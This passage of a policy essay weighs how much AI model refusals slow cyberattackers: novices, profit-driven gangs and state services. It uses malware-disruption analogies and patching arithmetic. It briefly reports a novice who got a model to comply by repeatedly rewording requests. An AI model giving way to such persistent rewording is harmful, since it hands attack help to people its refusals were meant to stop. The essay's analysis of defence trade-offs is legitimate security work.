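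In the same newsletter, Uren considers police operations against malware worthwhile even when the malware returns, because criminals have to spend time rebuilding and trust each other less. He notes that Bumblebee returned about five months after police disrupted it, and DanaBot within six. By the same reasoning, a refusal that holds until an open-weight model catches up could be worthwhile, because it would give defenders a similar amount of time. Uren could fairly answer that refusals, unlike seizing a criminal's servers, inconvenience defenders.

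How much a delay helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Suppose a model can exploit a certain flaw, and refusals keep that help from attackers for five months. If defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months, only about 18% will still be exposed when attackers catch up. If patching half of them takes a year, about 75% will be. Supporters of restriction therefore have to show that defenders can get the best models and act on what they find. Improving security, as Uren advises, also makes restriction more useful.

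### Novices, skilled criminals and states

In principle, refusals affect novices most, because they can't do the work themselves. RAND's first trial suggests that help at the start matters most to novices, so a refusal at that stage might end the attempt. An effective refusal matters even more when an agent needs only simple prompts. But a novice who keeps rewording requests may eventually get the model to comply, as the hacker in Addis Ababa did, and one who can follow instructions can buy access to an open-weight model. Refusals most likely stop casual novices and slow persistent ones, mostly on tasks that open-weight models can't yet do.

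Skilled criminals know how to divide up work, buy accounts and set up their own models, so refusals probably act mainly as an added expense, through lost hours, replacement accounts and weaker tools. That expense can still matter in a business that depends on volume. If a gang earns $600 from each of thousands of small victims, an extra $500 per attack removes most of its income, and it might drop those targets. The same $500 won't stop a gang that earns $20,000 from a typical victim.

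States can afford to host any open-weight model, and many have experts who can write exploits without one. But states are also the most likely to attack well-defended targets, where the best hosted models have the largest advantage, so denying them those models could reduce what they can do. A five-month delay may matter little to an espionage service that plans years ahead, but it could matter a great deal in a war, when a service such as the one behind GTG-20006 wants a drone manufacturer's designs while the drones are still in use.
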